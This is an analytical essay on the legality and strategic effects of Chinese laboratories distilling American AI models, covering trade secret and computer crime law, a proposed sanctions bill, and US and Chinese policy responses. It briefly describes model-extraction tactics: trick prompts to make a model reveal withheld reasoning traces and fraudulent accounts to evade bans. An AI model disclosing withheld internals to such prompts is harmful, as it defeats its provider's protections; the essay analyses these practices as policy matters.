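OpenAI's most useful precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife let anyone look up life insurance quotes online, and its competitors hired a hacker whose program collected more than 43 million of them. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that the database could be a trade secret even though the public could see each quote, and that using a program to take so many quotes could be improper. In 2024 the court upheld a finding of misappropriation.

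But the quotes in *Compulife* came from the secret database itself, so enough of them reproduced part of it. A language model writes each answer on request instead of retrieving it from a file, and 100,000 answers do not reproduce the model's weights or describe how OpenAI trained it. Sokhansanj also doubts that *Compulife* extends to mass distillation. OpenAI would have to identify the secret that the company took, and a general skill at mathematics is not a trade secret.

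Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate, because OpenAI sends customers only summaries of them, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). If the distilling company used trick prompts to make o1 reveal the full trace, it would have obtained something OpenAI deliberately withheld, and its use of false names would count heavily against it. Sokhansanj accepts that this would be a different case but sees no evidence that it has happened.

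The OpenAI executive's claim about "reasoning outputs" in the House report comes close to alleging that DeepSeek obtained hidden reasoning traces, but the phrase could also mean answers to reasoning problems. Anthropic's accusation gives that allegation less support, because a model asked to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer writes a new explanation, which may not match any hidden trace. A claim over ordinary answers would probably fail, but one over hidden traces could succeed if OpenAI had logs showing that DeepSeek obtained them.

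### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court held that he had not broken the Act because he was entitled to see the record, whatever his reason for looking.

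A customer that uses a legitimate account to train a rival model on the answers is in a similar position. It has misused information it was allowed to obtain, which breaches the contract but generally doesn't violate the CFAA. The ruling could also help the employee. If the job came with access to the weights, copying them for a competitor may not violate the CFAA, although it is still trade secret theft.

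*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* helps the distiller less than it first seems to. hiQ collected LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that this was probably not access "without authorization", since the pages were open to everyone. OpenAI's API is not open to everyone, because customers need an account and OpenAI excludes some countries. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, in part through fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

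The false accounts could turn the company's breach of contract into a crime. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to collect data after Facebook had ordered it to stop and blocked its internet address. A developer that opens new accounts each time OpenAI bans the old ones does much the same.

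The company would answer that it invented its credentials rather than stealing them, that it saw only the answers to its own questions, and that lying on a registration form only breaks the terms of service. *Van Buren* leaves some room for this argument, because the court did not decide whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from a contract or policy. Opening a first account under a false name may therefore not be an offence. Evading a regional block is more serious, and returning under a new name after a ban is probably an offence.

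Prosecutors might also charge wire fraud. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that lying to get a deal can be fraud even if the liar didn't intend the victim to lose money. Prosecutors would still have to show that the model's answers count as property.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* also suggests that computer crime law may fit better than trade secret law, and calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs are trade secrets. But it warns that prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China.

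### What the accusers have done

DeepSeek does not appear to have faced any of these claims in court. On 3 February 2025, days after OpenAI's accusation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Tokyo that the company had "no plans to sue DeepSeek right now". A lawsuit would have let DeepSeek's lawyers demand OpenAI's records. Sokhansanj's July 2026 survey of the possible claims mentions no lawsuit or charge against DeepSeek over distillation. Just Security wrote that companies that had extracted American models' capabilities had faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences.

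The joint advisory of September 2026 made a serious accusation but named a modest legal wrong, which AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* identifies as the violation of American companies' terms of service. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies distinguished distillation from mass extraction that breaks those terms. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* uses the word "illegally", but the word is the reporter's and not a quotation from the agencies.

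### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Some members of Congress want to give that breach of terms much heavier consequences. On 15 April 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

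- get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- violate terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop another model

The company in the example does all of these. Officials could infer its purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, so they would not need to find OpenAI's answers in its training data.

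The original text would not make distillation a crime or give OpenAI a new right to sue. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and officials would vote on whether to add those behind later attacks to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. The president could also freeze their American assets. People who violated those sanctions, such as an American executive who knowingly kept trading with a sanctioned laboratory, could face up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities" (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

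The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but objects that this definition is too broad and relies heavily on terms of service. OpenAI writes and can change its own terms, so a private company would help decide who could face federal sanctions. The original text also covers any foreign person who carries out an attack, wherever they are based. A French start-up that used a paid account in its own name to train a small model on ChatGPT's answers would meet the definition. Supporters can reply that the terms must specifically prohibit such training and that sanctions are optional. But the start-up would still depend on officials' restraint, and a definition that required deception or evasion would protect it better.

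Reports conflict on how far the bill has got. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, and the Congressional Budget Office dates the approval to 22 April. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) shows that Huizenga proposed in June to add the whole Act to another measure. On 10 July, *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reported that the House had passed the bill.

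Huxiu probably mistook the committee's vote for one by the full House. Official documents confirm no step beyond committee approval, and the Center for Data Innovation, also writing in July, mentions only that approval. The bill was not law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder bipartisan bill from October, would direct a federal standards agency to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

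### The charge of hypocrisy

American AI companies trained their models on books, articles and websites without asking the people who wrote them, and now object when others train on their models' answers. After Anthropic's February 2026 accusation, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security. But in court testimony this year, Sokhansanj reports, Musk acknowledged that his own company, xAI, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

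Two California rulings in June 2025 addressed American companies' own copying. In one of them, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without the owner's consent. He reasoned that the training had a very different purpose from the books themselves. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

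Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria, who later acquitted Ding of espionage, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had not produced adequate evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The issue remains unsettled, and authors and other copyright owners are still suing OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*.

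The authors in these cases owned what the AI companies copied. OpenAI probably doesn't own its model's answers, so its complaint against DeepSeek is weaker than theirs on the question of property. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* adds that OpenAI's own reliance on fair use makes it awkward for the company to call similar conduct theft. One difference favours OpenAI, because a distilled chatbot competes directly with the model it learned from, and courts are less forgiving of copying that produces a substitute. But that matters to a fair use defence, which a distiller needs only if copyright protects the answers.

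Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade restrictions, while authors can sue American companies. The ability to sue is a real difference, as the Anthropic settlement shows. The evasion of restrictions is a less clear-cut difference, since Just Security concedes that American companies' scraping may often have broken websites' terms, and Anthropic took books from pirate libraries. Just Security also argues that the government has a national security interest in stopping distillation, regardless of how American companies obtained their own data. That interest may justify sanctions, but it doesn't make the answers OpenAI's property.

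The hypocrisy would not give DeepSeek much of a defence in court, because OpenAI's treatment of novelists does not entitle a customer to break a contract or evade a ban. But the hypocrisy does count against calling the training itself theft, since American companies also trained their models on work that clearly belonged to other people.

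## Whether distillation gives China what earlier technology transfer gave it

Conduct can do the damage governments fear from theft even if no court would call it theft. Foreign carmakers signed their joint-venture contracts in China voluntarily, at least on paper, but American officials objected because the technology would stay there permanently. A company that trains a model by distillation also keeps that model, but it acquires less than a thief or a joint-venture partner would.

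| | Stolen designs | Forced technology transfer | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker ends up with | The design or program itself | Designs, and often training from the owner's engineers | The teacher's answers and a student trained on them |
| Whether the gain lasts without fresh access | Yes, until the design is out of date | Yes, and trained staff can develop it further | The student lasts, but learning from a newer teacher takes new answers |
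| Whether the owner can cut it off | Rarely, once the files have gone | Only by withholding newer technology or leaving China | The provider can block further collection but cannot recall the student |
| How far the state directs it | From fully (the army hackers of 2014) to not at all, as far as anyone has proved (Sinovel) | Fully, if the American account is right | No public proof of direction, though US agencies think Beijing probably knew |

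### What a distiller keeps

Sinovel got a working copy of AMSC's software, but a company that distils a model gets less than a copy, as the White House has acknowledged. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American frontier models, the most capable of their time. Models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", he wrote in a passage quoted by Asia Times. But they let foreign companies sell products that seem to match the original on selected tests, at a fraction of the cost.

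Kratsios also argued that the gains might not last. As detection improves, he wrote, companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. This is only partly right, because better detection cannot damage a student model that is already trained, and anyone who downloaded R1 in January 2025 can still run it. But it can make future student models worse. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which would make the collected text less useful for training.

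Stolen designs and distilled models both go out of date, so anyone who relies on either has to keep obtaining newer versions. They differ mainly in how quickly this happens. A wind turbine can run for twenty years, while a leading AI model may fall behind within months. A distiller can save a teacher model's answers and use them later to train a larger student model, but those answers will not reflect the teacher's later training.

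But the teacher's ability does not set a firm limit on the student's. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, the combination scored higher than either method alone. The models tested had at most 3 billion weights, about a thousandth the size of the largest Chinese models now in development. If the result holds at that scale, a laboratory could start from a rival's answers and then improve on them with its own training. Kratsios's remark about performance would then be true only of companies that do no further training after distillation.

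A distiller also learns little about how the teacher model was made. An engineer who spends years in a joint venture can learn why the foreign partner designs a part in a particular way and apply that to the next design. Claude's answers show how to solve a problem, but not how Anthropic trained Claude to solve it. DeepSeek had to develop its own training methods, whatever text it trained on.

The state's part is also less clear than in the older cases. Kratsios blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", which is not an accusation against the Chinese government, although Axios reported that he had accused "China-backed actors". Forced technology transfer required officials to apply pressure, but companies have their own commercial reasons to distil, and American companies do it to each other. A promise from Beijing like the one Xi made on hacking in 2015 would therefore help only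 if the Chinese government also policed its companies.

### The case that the damage is similar

Much AI research goes into experiments that fail, and a distiller can skip many of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Chinese companies using large-scale distillation developed their models in significantly less time and for less money. The agencies also claimed that distillation is the core of these companies' development. That claim is weaker, because they inferred it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and a company can use a technique heavily without depending on it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, conceded in spring 2026 that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without answers from American models, and only the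 Chinese companies could do that.

Distillation also weakens American chip controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power available for training models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that distillation is a way around these controls. DeepSeek's own cost estimates suggest that creating training examples takes far less computing power than reinforcement learning. A company that buys examples from Anthropic benefits from reinforcement learning that Anthropic has already done on its own chips.

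The third kind of damage is to the return on American investment. OpenAI told the House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on what American laboratories had developed. A company that has spent billions of dollars on research has to recover that money from customers, and a competitor that avoided part of the cost can charge less. If this happens often enough, investors have less reason to pay for the next round of research. The argument is sound in principle, but the loss is hard to measure. A court could estimate the damage to AMSC because the company lost one very large customer. DeepSeek's low prices, however, also reflect its own engineering, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the saving came from distillation.

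*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) presents distillation as a continuation of twenty years in which China took intellectual property by every available means, from economic inducements to espionage. Which of these means a competitor used may matter little to an American company that loses sales.

### The case that it is different

A distiller still needs chips, both to train the student and to serve it to customers. Uren reports that DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend processors, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the model significantly. According to IAPS, V4 was reportedly trained on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. IAPS argues that advanced chips also let a distiller make more use of the answers it collects from American models. Distillation reduces the computing power needed for a given result, so it makes the chip controls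 less effective but not useless.

America is only partly responsible for China's shortage of chips. Asia Times reports that Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200. Howard Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said on 22 April that Nvidia had not yet sold them any, three months after Trump approved the exports.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 the day after Kratsios's memo and said it trailed the best models by three to six months. IAPS cites a British government estimate that the leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind. Neither figure measures how much distillation helped, because the gap might have been much wider without it, but both suggest that distillation has not been enough for Chinese labs to catch up.

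The DeepSeek case differs most from the older ones in that DeepSeek gives its models away. American companies can download its weights, read its papers and use both in their own products, whereas Sinovel did not publish AMSC's software. China's commerce ministry made this point in September 2026 and added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Just Security acknowledges that sanctions would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

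Open weights do not compensate the company whose model was distilled, though, and may increase its losses, since its customers can now run a free alternative. Other Chinese laboratories can use the weights as well, and Just Security warns that American capabilities could pass through them to the Chinese military without the original safety restrictions. DeepSeek's openness is a good argument that distillation harms the United States as a whole less than the theft of secret designs did, but not that it harms OpenAI or Anthropic less.

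### The delays of November 2026

If Chinese laboratories continually depend on distillation, rather than having gained from it once, their progress should slow when American companies make it harder. The closest thing to a test of this so far is a Reuters article from late November 2026, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It covered two of DeepSeek's competitors, and all its details about delays came from anonymous people familiar with the companies.

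Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but was now aiming for the end of the year. Two people said the model had fallen behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. In *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, Constantin (2026) reports that a person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed its work too. As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot started distilling Google's and Meta's instead.

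A new chip rule threatened further delays. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in other countries to use American chips without importing them. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced restrictions meant to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced models this way (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Under the rule, anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre needs an export licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than a set limit. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the limit at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

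The rule took effect on 19 November, a week before the Reuters article, and gave companies with sales under way 90 days to obtain licences, so it is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date. Its effects were still predictions, and one person said it could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it lost all its overseas computing. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

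The delay attributed to safeguards has already happened, but it is short and has other possible causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, and large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. People close to a company may also prefer to blame American measures for its missed deadlines. The delay attributed to chips is longer, but it has not happened yet and may not, since Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

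The reports still support the view that these two companies depend on continuing access to American models, whereas an engineer with a complete set of stolen drawings needs no further access to their owner. But Moonshot's move to Google and Meta suggests that a distiller blocked by one provider may just switch to another. To prevent this, American companies would have to coordinate their defences, and Bloomberg reported in April, according to Just Security, that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they told each other. Z.AI also had an alternative that didn't require a new model to distil. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

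### The American response

In 2018 the first tariffs came less than four months after the trade representative's Section 301 findings. The response to distillation has been much slower and milder. In NSTM-4 Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo was a non-binding policy statement, and The Next Web reported no sanctions alongside it. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. Congress had still not passed H.R. 8283, which would authorise sanctions.

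Uren thought these measures resembled the ineffective ones of the previous twenty years. He criticised Kratsios for leaving out chip controls, which Uren considers America's only structural advantage in AI. Uren suspected the White House did not want a quarrel over chips just before Trump's meeting with Xi in May.

The government's treatment of DeepSeek suggests that he was right about the diplomacy. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. By June 2026 the administration had not done so because it was wary of increasing tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The public case against DeepSeek also went beyond distillation, since a State Department official had accused it of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

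On 24 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the list, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but not DeepSeek. Officials accused the seven of diverting chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). DeepSeek does not appear to have been listed since.

Just Security sees some value in restraint, because a president who may but need not impose sanctions can offer to withhold them if Chinese laboratories stop distilling. That only works if the laboratories believe the threat, and months of inaction on an approved listing gave them little reason to. The November chip rule was a far more serious step, but it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil. The United States has therefore put real economic pressure on Chinese AI without having to prove, or even allege, that any particular company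 copied an American model.

### China's response

Beijing has rejected the accusations and threatened to retaliate. On 9 September, days after the joint advisory, a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but did not specify what they would be.

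Some Chinese commentators describe the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The phrase comes from the nineteenth-century economist Friedrich List, who wrote that Britain had grown rich behind tariffs and then urged free trade on everyone else. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, applied it to Anthropic in June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's progress and that Chinese companies had advanced with lawfully obtained data.

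The argument has some force, because American AI companies also built their models on other people's work without permission. But if a company refuses to sell answers to a competitor, the competitor can still do its own research, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Tian's assurance about lawful data also doesn't address Anthropic's detailed claims about fraudulent accounts.

China is preparing to protect its own technology. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 additions to the prohibited category and 26 to the restricted one. The draft would ban, for example, exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that China used to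 depend on imported technology but now also exports it, so it has to keep its core technology from leaving the country. The commerce ministry presented the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad, but not access through an API. An American company could therefore keep collecting answers from a Chinese model, which is consistent with Beijing's view that distillation is normal. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so Americans could keep using what DeepSeek has published. Future releases are less certain, because open-source exports would go through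 a simplified licensing process that the Chinese government could use to decide how much of the next model Americans see.
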